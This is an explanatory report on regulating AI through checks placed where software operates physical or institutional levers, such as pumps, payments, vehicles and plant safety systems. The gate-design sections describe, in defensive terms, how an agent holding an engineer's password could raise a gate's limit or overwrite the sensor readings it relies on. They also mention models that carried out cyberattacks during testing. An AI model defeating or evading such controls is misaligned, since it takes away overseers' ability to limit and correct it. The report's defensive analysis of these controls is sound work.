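# Regulating AI at the points where software controls physical or institutional systems

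## Algorithms, levers and the checks between them

Regulation at actuation points governs artificial intelligence by limiting what software may control, while leaving the software itself unregulated. A company could train any AI system it liked, but could not connect it to a dosing pump, an aircraft's control surfaces or a payment network without a check in between. The approach depends on distinguishing models from levers. A model is a trained algorithm that turns inputs into outputs, such as text, numbers or a classification, and by itself changes nothing outside the computer. A lever is anything that, when operated, changes the world outside the computer. Levers can be physical, such as a valve or a rudder, or institutional, such as a payment, a share trade or a decision to stop someone's benefits.

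Software was used in both physical and institutional systems long before the current generation of AI. The US tax authority began selecting returns for audit by computer in 1962, the Navy's Aegis weapons system entered service in 1983, and FICO's algorithmic credit score appeared in 1989, according to a commentary from the University of Florida (2026).

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that he worried about AI and robotics because of "the fact that they affect the world in a direct, physical manner". He had just signed a public statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and explained that he took the risk seriously but did not expect extinction. He also worried about "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker defeat every copy of a system at once. He repeated a point from his 2018 book that most of the security risks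 of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with human drivers. If he is right, much of the danger comes from connecting software to the brakes and steering, whatever algorithm the software uses.

### One command to a pump, one to a bank

At a water plant, for example, a pump injects chlorine into the supply. A model reads the flow and quality measurements and outputs a number, 2.4 (an illustrative figure), for the milligrams of chlorine per litre. The number has no physical effect until the pump's programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that runs the machine, acts on it. Another program copies the number to the PLC, which converts it into a motor speed and sends an electrical signal that turns the pump. The pump is the lever, and the PLC's output is the actuation point, where a software output becomes an operation of a lever.

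A gate is a check at an actuation point that can refuse, limit or delay a command, whatever produced it. Here it might be a few lines of code in the PLC that compare each requested dose with a permitted range, say 0.5 to 4. Plants often set such limits on the operator's screen, but Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* recommends a further check in the PLC itself, which can substitute a default value when a request is out of range. Peterson (2021), which presented the list of practices this advice comes from, wrote that the check would "certainly" have prevented the attack reported that year at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where someone raised the lye setting to a dangerous level.

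The permitted range also sets part of the model's authority, meaning how much it can change through a lever, how fast and how often. A PLC that accepts any dose from 0.5 to 4, but only in steps of 0.2 every ten minutes, gives the model less authority than one that lets the dose cross the same range in a single jump.

Real plants have more layers than this. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, describes levels that run from sensors and actuators at level 0, through PLCs at level 1 and supervisory systems above them, to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at the lower levels and large language models at the top. The agencies advise plants to set safe operating bounds, to limit AI's active control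 of equipment when no human is in the loop, and to keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". So even the engineers' own guidance restricts the type of model as well as its control of the machine.

The second command goes to a bank. A firm pays its invoices using an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools with little supervision. The firm is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use. The agent's model reads an invoice and produces a line of structured text with a payee, an account number and an amount, 4,800 dollars. Ordinary software turns that line into a request and sends it to the bank with the firm's credentials. The bank's system checks the credentials, the balance, the payment limits and perhaps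 a list of approved payees, and it may hold a payment to a new payee until a person confirms it. These checks are the gate. The actuation point is when the bank's system accepts the instruction and changes the ledger. The payment is the lever. No object moves, but the payment works because banks, courts and customers all treat the ledger entry as money changing hands.

An agent's authority over a bank account is easy to compute. Suppose the bank caps each payment at 5,000 dollars and allows twenty a day, and the firm's accountant reviews the account once a week. The most the agent can lose between reviews is 5,000 × 20 × 7, or 700,000 dollars. That limit holds however capable the model is, and even if it malfunctions or a thief controls it, provided the agent has no other way to move money.

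### The proposal and its neighbours

In its strongest form, the proposal would let anyone train, publish, copy and run any model, with no licence and no limit on computing power. The law would instead name the levers whose misuse could do serious harm. Each lever's owner would have to keep a gate in front of it and cap the authority that software has through it. The owner would be liable for the damage if the gate failed. The same limits would apply whether a command came from a language model, an old script, an intruder or a tired operator. Under this proposal, rules on models are unnecessary because every harm must pass through some lever, and the levers are guarded.

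The last sentence separates the proposal from the ordinary engineering advice, which hardly anyone disputes, that dangerous machines should have limits. One reason not to focus on the model, according to an article in Fortune (2026), is that nobody can test a system in advance against every tool it might use, especially tools that do not exist yet.

Most other proposals fall into three families, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, tell apart by what triggers the rule:

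- A use-based rule applies because of what someone uses an AI system for, and regulation at actuation points is its narrowest form, with the trigger shrunk from a purpose to a single operation.
- A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, such as its capabilities or the computing power that went into training it.
- An entity-based rule applies because of the kind of company that develops the AI, for instance one that spends more than a certain sum a year on AI research.

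Use-based rules and gates differ more than they appear to. In 2024 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard urged lawmakers to regulate applications in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not model development (quoted in Willison, 2024). These would be use-based rules, and one for healthcare could cover a model that drafts letters to patients. A rule at the actuation point would cover the infusion pump but not the letters.

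The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) offers another way to place the proposal, by listing seven groups of actors between the silicon chip and the eventual harm, from chip makers to end users. The sixth group is "enabling platforms", such as marketplaces and gig-work services, through which digital outputs turn into goods and labour. The Institute calls these platforms the last major chokepoint before harm occurs, and also notes that they often cannot tell whether an AI system or a person is behind a transaction. This is a serious obstacle for any rule that singles out AI, but not for a gate that holds every customer to the same limit.

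### Three conditions from computer security

A gate does little good if commands can go around it or if the system it restrains can switch it off. Computer security has a standard treatment of this problem. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer when some might be hostile and any could write and run programs. Its central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

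Anderson required such a mechanism to be tamper-proof, to operate on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would have fixed this but made the mechanism far too large to test completely, because the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. It was also not tamper-proof, since testers had already broken into it several times.

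Carried over from files to levers, the requirements become complete mediation, independence and testability.

Complete mediation means that every route to a lever passes through the gate. A range check on the operator's screen covers only what people type at that screen. A maintenance laptop, or a program elsewhere on the network, can bypass it by writing directly to the PLC's memory, so the check belongs in the PLC. Even then, a second chlorine pump that feeds the same pipe without a gate could still overdose the water. Mediation therefore has to cover every way of dosing the water, and an inspector who looks at one device at a time can miss a gap.

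Independence means that whatever issues the commands cannot alter or disable the gate. The pump's range check is software running on a PLC, which engineers can reprogram. An agent that holds an engineer's password can do the same and change the upper limit of 4. Whatever issues the commands must also be unable to alter the gate's inputs. If the PLC relies on a chlorine sensor and the model can overwrite the sensor's reading, the gate is useless even if its program is unchanged.

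Testability means that the gate can recognise forbidden outcomes from what it can observe. This goes beyond Anderson's requirement, which concerned the size of the mechanism and which a simple range check easily meets. A reference monitor only has to look up in a table whether something is permitted, but a gate on a lever has to recognise bad outcomes from its measurements alone.

Better measurements help. Wypior, reprinting the PLC guidance, gives the example of a metered pump that draws from a tank with a level gauge. The fall in the tank's volume V between two times should equal the metered flow q added up over the interval:

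V(t₁) − V(t₂) = ∫ q dt, taken from t₁ to t₂

If the meter shows 2 litres a minute for half an hour, the tank should hold 60 litres less. A drop of 90 litres means the meter is wrong, the tank is leaking or someone has falsified a reading. The comparison does not detect a dose that is within range but wrong for today's water.

The bank's position is worse, since a forged invoice for 4,800 dollars can look exactly like a genuine one. When the gate cannot detect the harm, the only remaining safeguard is the cap on authority, which limits the size of the fraud but does not stop it.

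The reference monitor in Anderson's report depends on the system having correctly identified its users, on the building and communication lines being secure, and on the hardware working. A gate on a pump depends on the same things. The report also found that the machines of its time could run a reasonably secure query system if trustworthy people built and maintained it and users could only submit queries. Once users could write general programs, the machines could not protect themselves. An AI system that can only request a dose is like the user who submits queries, while an agent that can write and run code is like the user who writes programs.

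### What would make the line stable

A statute has to work across many industries and outlast several generations of software, so sound checks on particular machines are not a sufficient basis for regulation. Legislators must also be able to define in words what counts as a lever, regulators must be able to keep the list of levers current, and guarding those levers must prevent the harm.

The proposal is easier to draft in one respect, because a rule about pumps does not have to define AI. The Good Science Project, a research-policy group, objected to one definition so broad that it would cover the autocorrect in a nearly 20-year-old copy of Microsoft Word, because autocorrect makes recommendations. A rule about levers must instead define what counts as operating something. For physical levers, wording already exists in the definition of operational technology from NIST, the US standards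 institute, which covers programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment and "detect or cause a direct change". The scope of such a rule would depend heavily on what "direct" means. A lender is free to ignore a credit score, but if its software approves every applicant above 700 and rejects the rest, the score determines the decision, even though nobody has altered the scoring algorithm.

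Keeping the list current is harder, because things become levers without anyone redesigning them. The forum post *Controlling AGI Risk* gives the example of an office chair, which is made for sitting but is heavy enough to injure someone if it falls from a height. The post recommends constraining AI at its actuators and signal pathways, but concedes that modifying every tool and object is neither practical nor affordable. A regulator therefore has to choose which ones to cover, and that choice goes out of date as their uses change. An email account, for example, becomes a lever when a supplier's computer starts accepting orders by email. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that people who want to evade a platform's controls can move to a less regulated one.

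The strong form of the proposal is weakest on prevention, because it assumes that every harm passes through a lever. Some harms clearly do. As the Institute observes, nobody can make a biological weapon without ingredients, and a seller can refuse to supply them. But its catalogue of AI harms also includes disinformation and the psychological damage that chatbots may do to vulnerable users, which require only a person reading a screen. A legislature could count the screen as a lever, but the list of levers would then cover nearly every use of a model, and a rule meant to leave computation free would regulate most of what models produce.

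## Arguments for regulating what AI may operate

Regulating what AI may operate would not prevent harms that AI can cause through a screen alone, but it could still be the best available rule for other harms. Supporters give five reasons for preferring it to regulating models. These concern how easily models spread, what else could do the same damage, how defences fail, whether it is fair to restrict something before it has caused harm, and what the US Constitution allows.

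### Models spread, hospitals stay put

In February 2026 John deVadoss argued in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that models can be copied at almost no cost, while hospitals, utilities and payment networks stay where they are. Once a developer publishes a model, which is a file of numbers, anyone can download it and run it in another country. A hospital has an address, a licence it can lose and managers whom a court can summon. Rules that work only if officials can find someone to inspect or fine should therefore apply to the hospital. DeVadoss would sort uses into tiers by risk and enforce the rules at specific points. Such a scheme would presumably regulate infusion pumps more strictly than letter-writing tools.

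Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give evidence for the premise about copying in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government powers. They write that nuclear non-proliferation has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no such bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones, so restricting a model's release would delay public access to similar capabilities only by months. Steffenson, who manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, similarly writes that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to help defenders prepare for its Claude Mythos Preview model, may give them more time, but that the people who run critical infrastructure still have to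 find out whether their systems can survive an attack.

Models are cheap to copy but expensive to train. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that only a few companies can afford the data and computing power for the largest models, and that these companies keep control of core components. Until such a company publishes its model or has it stolen, inspectors can find the company as easily as they can find a hospital. The ease of copying therefore shows that rules on models become easier to evade after publication, but not that rules on developers fail before then.

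Points of control are also less fixed than the argument suggests. A payment network stays in place, but a swindler can open accounts on it under fifty names and close them the same week. A regulator can rely on finding the network's operator, which is a reason to place controls at the bank rather than with the customer.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that, when sorting uses of AI into tiers, it may be a mistake to call a whole field such as insurance or hiring "high-risk", because tasks within one field can differ more than the fields do. For example, a benefits office may use AI both to read scanned forms and to decide who gets paid. Regulating the payment decision itself avoids this problem, but this approach requires a much longer list of things to regulate.

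### The same weapon without AI

In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to controls on AI research. In *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, he pointed out that people had reached the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without anything we would now call AI. He argued that engineers could build swarms of killer drones the same way, so banning AI in weapons would not eliminate the weapons. In his view, people who object to what these weapons do should try to ban that instead.

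This argument rests on the idea that the harm an AI can do depends more on what it is allowed to operate than on how intelligent it is. A kitchen timer wired to a bomb is more dangerous than a highly capable model connected to nothing. Brooks also asked supporters of regulation to name one person who would have to behave differently, and to say how that would make the world safer. Supporters of rules on what AI may operate can answer that the manager of a water plant would have to put a dose limit in the pump's controller.

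Rules that name a technology encourage people to switch to another. Wang and colleagues give the example of the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which gave them commercially useful traits without bringing them under the law, although the resulting crops may be at least as risky. Such rules also risk covering too much, including software like autocorrect. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, challenges the reader to exclude a light switch from Colorado's definition of an AI system. The definition requires the machine to "infer" how to produce its output, which a light switch arguably does not do, but a thermostat is a harder case. *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development*, from a16z,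 a venture capital firm with a financial stake in AI companies, makes the same point by noting that the law punishes people who hit someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers.

Brooks's examples show that AI is not necessary for the harm, but a ban would be futile only if the alternatives were about as cheap and easy. Suppose a drone that picks its own targets costs 500 dollars to build with a free vision model and 50,000 dollars without one. An effective ban on using the model would price out most criminals, though it would not stop a government. Brooks thought the point moot because AI was "not particularly powerful". That was reasonable in 2017, but it does not describe the models that carried out cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face and on Australian and US government websites during companies' own experiments in the summer of 2026 (MacCarthy and Beier,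 2026, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*).

As the drone example shows, this approach also depends on the owner of a system wanting it guarded. A water company has good reason to keep its pumps within limits, but someone who builds a drone to kill people owns the motors and the explosive, and will not restrict how software uses either. The law can still act against the seller of the explosive, but that regulates the sale rather than the drone's operation.

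### Capability, power and many gates

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for defences outside the model. They distinguish capability, what an AI system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear losing control of AI expect growing capability to give a system more power, and that power to lead to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but propose to stop it from turning into power. They say many researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that this is possible, and so try to ensure that even a very powerful system's goals match people's.

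In this report, a system's power is the sum of its authority through every lever it can reach. Engineers have long known ways to limit that power. Narayanan and Kapoor list several, including "least privilege" (giving a program only the access its task requires), fail-safes that return a machine to a safe state when something goes wrong, and designs that let people reverse an action. None of these depends on who or what issues the command, or why.

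A model often receives too little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In a typical phishing attack, someone collects personal details from social media, picks targets, writes each a convincing message and then uses the passwords the targets give away. If the model is asked only to write the message, the request could be for marketing or for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen mail filters, browser warnings and login security, which already work against human fraudsters. Only some of these are gates in the strict sense. A mail filter, for example, limits which messages reach a reader but doesn't stop the reader from sending money.

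Supporters also argue that relying on a few guarded models creates a single point of failure. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1,000 water plants each have a gate with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the expected number of plants that fail is 1,000 × 0.01, or ten a year, and the chance that every gate holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the plants instead have no gates and the country relies on one restriction on models, also with a 1 per cent chance of failing, the average is still ten plants a year, but in most years none fails and in a bad one all 1,000 do. Towns that lose safe water can get help from their neighbours when there are ten of them, but probably not when there are a thousand at once.

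Having many gates therefore makes failures smaller but not rarer, and only if the gates fail independently. If 400 of the plants bought the same controller with the same flaw, an attacker who finds the flaw can get into all 400. Narayanan and Kapoor use the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s to warn against depending on a few models, and the warning applies equally to depending on a few suppliers of gates.

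Their case also assumes that AI gains power one step at a time. Before an organisation trusts a system with serious decisions, they reason, the system will have to prove itself on less serious ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This is a fair account of how a hospital buys software, but it does not fit the cyberattacks of summer 2026. The models involved were still in research and testing, as MacCarthy and Beier stress, so no customer had decided what to trust them with.

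In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They use this test against limits on releasing models. A law requiring gates at every water plant would also meet the first two criteria, since it would act before any harm and impose costs on plants that are not responsible for any attack. But they also argue that an intervention needs more justification when a less restrictive one would do. This favors gates over release bans, because a dose limit restricts no one who wants to run the plant properly, while a ban denies everyone the model.

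Neither author supports leaving models entirely alone. In their 2025 essay, they favoured transparency requirements for developers and open model releases, though they conceded that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The Institute for Law & AI similarly notes that spreading AI among more hands may make rules harder to enforce. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. They call it the most neglected part of a "broad portfolio of defenses" that also includes alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. This supports building gates, but not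 the strong form of the proposal, in which gates replace every rule on models.

### Capability is not guilt

Stoica (2026) argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that governments should treat AI the way they treat people who could commit crimes. Everyone is capable of committing a crime, but states do not imprison everyone as a precaution. They punish the act, make the person responsible pay for the damage and investigate what went wrong. Ion Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley and executive chairman of the technology companies Arena, Databricks and Anyscale, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

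He proposes continuous, independent assessment of how AI systems behave in use, with testing before release as a baseline. Whatever is illegal for a person would stay illegal when AI does it, and regulation would go no further than that. Obligations would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get some legal protection.

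Stoica's comparison of AI systems with people shows that capability alone is a poor reason to forbid something, but it doesn't rule out requiring qualifications in advance. He observes that societies regulate driving and medicine partly through "baseline qualifications". An unlicensed surgeon, for example, breaks the law before hurting anyone. If AI systems are to be treated like people, a legislature could require a model to be qualified before it does comparable work.

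The argument also supports liability more than gates, since a gate is itself a precaution. A hospital locks its medicine cabinet to all its nurses without accusing any of them, which is compatible with Stoica's principle as long as the lock applies to everyone. A limit that applied only to AI and let a human operator set any dose would go beyond the boundary he draws.

Liability works only if someone can pay. A court can't fine a model, so the developer, the deployer or the lever's owner has to be liable. A company with assets of 10 million dollars might run software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 1 million dollars a year. But the company can lose at most its 10 million, so its own expected loss is 10,000 dollars a year, and on purely financial grounds it should spend no more than that on prevention. An insurance requirement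 would narrow the gap. A gate would too, because it prevents some of the damage however little money the company has, and this is a better reason for gates than the analogy with crime.

### Code as speech

The constitutional argument starts from a dispute in the 1990s over US export rules for encryption software. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger each challenged the rules under the First Amendment as a restriction on free speech. In 1996, a federal court in California accepted that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. Two years later, an Ohio court refused to follow that ruling in Junger's case. According to Internet Library's summary, the Ohio judge found that people export encryption software overwhelmingly "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

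Junger won on appeal in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code, while admitting that the question was difficult because code is both expressive and functional. The court sent the case back for reconsideration because the government had since amended its rules. Other parts of the law also treat code as both expressive and functional. *Code as Speech*, an article on these cases, points out that a programmer can copyright source code like a book and patent it like a machine.

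In *Universal v. Corley*, film studios sued a website publisher over DeCSS, a program that unscrambles DVDs. The appeals court again treated code as both speech and function. But it upheld an order barring the publisher from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, because the underlying law targeted what the program does. Courts review such laws under intermediate scrutiny, a test that is easier for the government to meet. The government must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

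A rule about what AI software may operate should survive a legal challenge more easily than a rule about who may write or publish the software. This is clearly true for a chlorine pump, because a dose limit doesn't restrict anyone's expression, so a court would hardly need to consider the First Amendment.

The cases give less support to the claim that courts would strike down rules on models. The *Corley* order banned publication, and the court upheld it. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous model off the internet could cite the case and argue that a human reader can learn even less from a model's billions of numbers than from source code. None of these cases involved such a file. Some states have since moved to protect computation through "right to compute" statutes, which would matter only where they apply.

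The advantage also disappears for some institutional levers. If a legislature counted an email account or a publishing platform as a lever, the gate would have to filter messages. That rule would regulate expression directly and probably face a stricter legal test than a rule on the model.

### Levers that nobody has listed

These arguments are easiest to apply to a pump, because everyone knows in advance that it is dangerous and who runs it. With general-purpose models, the dangers and operators are harder to identify in advance. A witness before Canada's Parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, said that no one can count all the applications of a system such as ChatGPT, and compared regulating them one by one to "whac-a-mole". The witness accepted that this matters most for the more extreme risks. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* makes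 a similar objection, adding that rules on particular uses cannot deal with systems that evade control.

Supporters can reply that a gate can work without information about what the AI is being used for. The bank's limit of 5,000 dollars a payment works whether the agent is buying paper or laundering money. This also answers an objection from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, which *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes and rejects. He fears that regulating use means checking on everyone's use of everything, and ends in universal surveillance, whereas a gate on a pump requires monitoring only the pump. But the reply works only for levers that already have gates. If regulators keep adding levers to the list as they discover new routes to harm, the surveillance he fears becomes more plausible.

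AI can also create new ways around existing controls. Wang and colleagues, who generally favour rules on uses and consequences, describe three ways this could happen in biology. A model could merge several steps of a weapon's development into one, find a recipe that uses ordinary materials in place of controlled ones, or cut the time and cost that now discourage people from trying. The second is the most serious for regulators who control a list of materials, for instance by screening DNA orders, because the new recipe may use nothing on the list. They think the physical barriers probably remain intact for now, even if AI makes the knowledge easier to get. They advise regulators to check whether AI has weakened the barriers at each step from intention to harm. Older laws have a similar weakness if legislators wrote them with other industries in mind, which is part of what Ramzanali and Lenhart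 (2026) call "regulatory debt" in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

For these reasons Wang and colleagues would regulate the technology itself only as a last resort, when rules on uses and consequences are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. One of their examples is fake sexual images of real people. A generator can produce them cheaply and in large numbers, and the harm is immediate, so punishing users or ordering websites to take the images down often comes too late. They suggest that a legislature might require a filter in the image generator, but add that people have so far found ways around such filters.

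## Limits on machinery: interlocks, safety systems and operating bounds

Engineers limited what controllers could do to machines long before the controllers were computers. One way to do this is with an interlock, which makes an action impossible unless a certain condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, stops when anyone opens its door, because the door operates a switch in the power supply. Regulation at actuation points needs its gates to work like this, so that they can restrain a model nobody fully understands. The case for such regulation should be strongest for machinery, since the dangers are physical and engineers can draw on decades of practice and accident reports.

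### A limit that ignores the driver

Consider a car approaching a wall at speed v, with a gate that can apply the brakes. The brakes take a time τ to bite and then slow the car at a rate a. The car covers a distance vτ during the delay and a further v²/2a while it brakes, so it can stop in time only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ vτ + v²/2a

At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), a delay of 0.5 seconds uses up 10 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33.3 metres. The gate has to act while the wall is at least 43.3 metres away.

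The formula doesn't depend on the driver, so a learner and a neural network get the same 43.3 metres. But the gate's designer needs an accurate description of the car and the road. If rain halves the braking rate, the distance rises to 76.7 metres, and a gate still set for a dry road will brake too late.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes situations that break no rule yet from situations that are safe. Its example is a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it will, because it needs about 189 metres to stop with the brakes described above. The paper uses the term "safe set" only for the states from which a machine can stay within its limits indefinitely, given what its brakes or motors can do.

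The range check on the chlorine pump is much cruder, because it tests only the command. That isn't enough for a car, since an instruction to drive at 20 metres a second is ordinary on an open road and fatal 30 metres from a wall. Whenever a machine carries momentum, heat or pressure, its gate has to measure the machine's current state and work out where that state can lead. A legislature can write a permitted range into a schedule, but it can't do the same with a safe set, which requires an engineer's model of each machine.

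### Handing over to a simpler controller

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, builds this calculation into a control system. An advanced, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to a simple, verified backup controller when necessary. In the car, the backup might only brake.

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The module checks only at intervals, and designers cannot be sure what the advanced controller will do between checks, so they commonly shrink the recoverable region by the most the machine's state could change in that time. Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate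 at 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the advanced controller applies full power just after a check. By the next check, the car has travelled 2 metres and sped up from 20 to 20.3 metres a second, and it needs 44.5 metres to stop. The module therefore has to take over at about 46.5 metres instead of 43.3.

The US Air Force uses a system of this kind on its F-16s, where the unverified controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

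For a regulator, the main advantage of such a gate is that it doesn't need fresh approval whenever the controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues explain that verifying the gate gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work after updating the controller. If the manufacturer installed a new model in the controller in March, an inspector who had approved the car's braking system in January would not have to return. They add that the gate should increase confidence in a controller but can't substitute for having some confidence in it already.

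*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the backup and the decision module to run in every control cycle, so a crash in an operating system they share with the main controller can remove the protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex with both components on a separate chip, and uses it to guard against malware in the main controller. Its decision module monitors the computer's behaviour as well as the machine's.

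The backup also needs something safe to do. A car can stop and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight or a patient's ventilator can't safely be turned off. According to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a conventional system will seldom be able to take over from AI, because an operator who had one that could do the job would have used it in the first place. Control would usually pass to a person. The lack of a conventional replacement matters less where stopping is enough, since braking is far easier than driving, but it is a serious obstacle where the process has to carry on.

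The gate must also be able to measure the danger. The formula for the car needs the distance to the wall, which in a self-driving car may come from a neural network that processes camera images. If the gate and the driving software rely on the same network and it misses the wall, both will fail. A separate radar would help. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose turning the network's output into an explicit map of objects and distances that ordinary software can check, though they acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the map. They favour Simplex for the final layer of protection, but would not let large general-purpose models control a vehicle directly. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test how well the combination works.

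Even a gate that measures correctly protects only against the dangers its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mostly check for immediate hazards such as collisions or leaving the road. A vehicle can pass all these checks and still reach a position from which it can't complete its route or keep out of a restricted area. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a similar case, a rover that must reach a power station before its battery runs out. Its success depends on several components, whose advanced controllers may not guarantee the properties it needs.

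Caution also has drawbacks. Designers who want a quick calculation have to treat some recoverable states as unrecoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tries to reduce this trade-off by adjusting the safe region to circumstances. If a gate interrupts work too often, the people who run the machine have a reason to turn it off.

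### The chance that a safety system is already broken

Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems that are separate from the ordinary controls. Each system consists of a sensor, a small logic computer and a valve or switch. One might cut off the feed to a reaction vessel when the pressure passes 10 bar. The international standards that govern these systems are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to the process industries.

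A system like this can stand idle for years, so the main worry is that it has failed without anyone noticing. Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. At a time t after a test, the chance that the system has failed is about λt. Averaging over the whole interval gives the average probability of failure on demand:

PFDavg ≈ (1/T) ∫ λt dt, taken from 0 to T, = λT/2

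With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044, or about 1 chance in 230 that the safety system will not respond if the pressure passes 10 bar.

Plants that need better odds install two channels, either of which can cut the feed. If the channels failed independently, the average chance of finding both broken would be (λT)²/3, or 0.000026. But they may share a manufacturer, a power supply and a careless technician. Engineers therefore assume that a fraction β of failures disables both at once. With β at 5 per cent:

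PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.000023 + 0.000219 ≈ 0.00024

The second channel makes the system about 18 times more dependable. Roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third identical channel would add very little.

An accident requires both a broken safety system and a controller that pushes the pressure past the limit. If the plant's ordinary controls cross the limit once a decade, the expected number of accidents with a single channel is 0.1 × 0.0044, or 0.00044 a year. Now suppose the owner installs an optimiser that earns more from higher pressure and crosses the limit every day. Under the old controls, the yearly test usually found a broken safety system before the pressure next crossed the limit. With the optimiser, the pressure crosses the limit within a day of the breakdown and causes an accident. The accident rate therefore rises to nearly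 λ, the rate at which the safety system breaks, which is 0.0088 a year and about twenty times the old accident rate. Multiplying 365 by 0.0044 would wrongly give 1.6 accidents a year, even though the safety system breaks only about once in 114 years.

| Safety system | Pressure passes the limit | Accidents a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Once a decade | 0.00044 | 2,300 years |
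| One channel | Every day | 0.0088 | 114 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared failures | Once a decade | 0.000024 | 41,000 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared failures | Every day | 0.00051 | 2,000 years |

Daily demands on the limit cancel the entire benefit of the second channel, since the last row is slightly worse than the first. IEC 61508 accounts for this. It grades safety systems from level 1 to level 4 and uses a different measure when demands come more than once a year. The same single channel, with no change to the equipment, qualifies for level 2 when the limit is needed only in rare emergencies, but only for level 1 when the controller relies on it daily.

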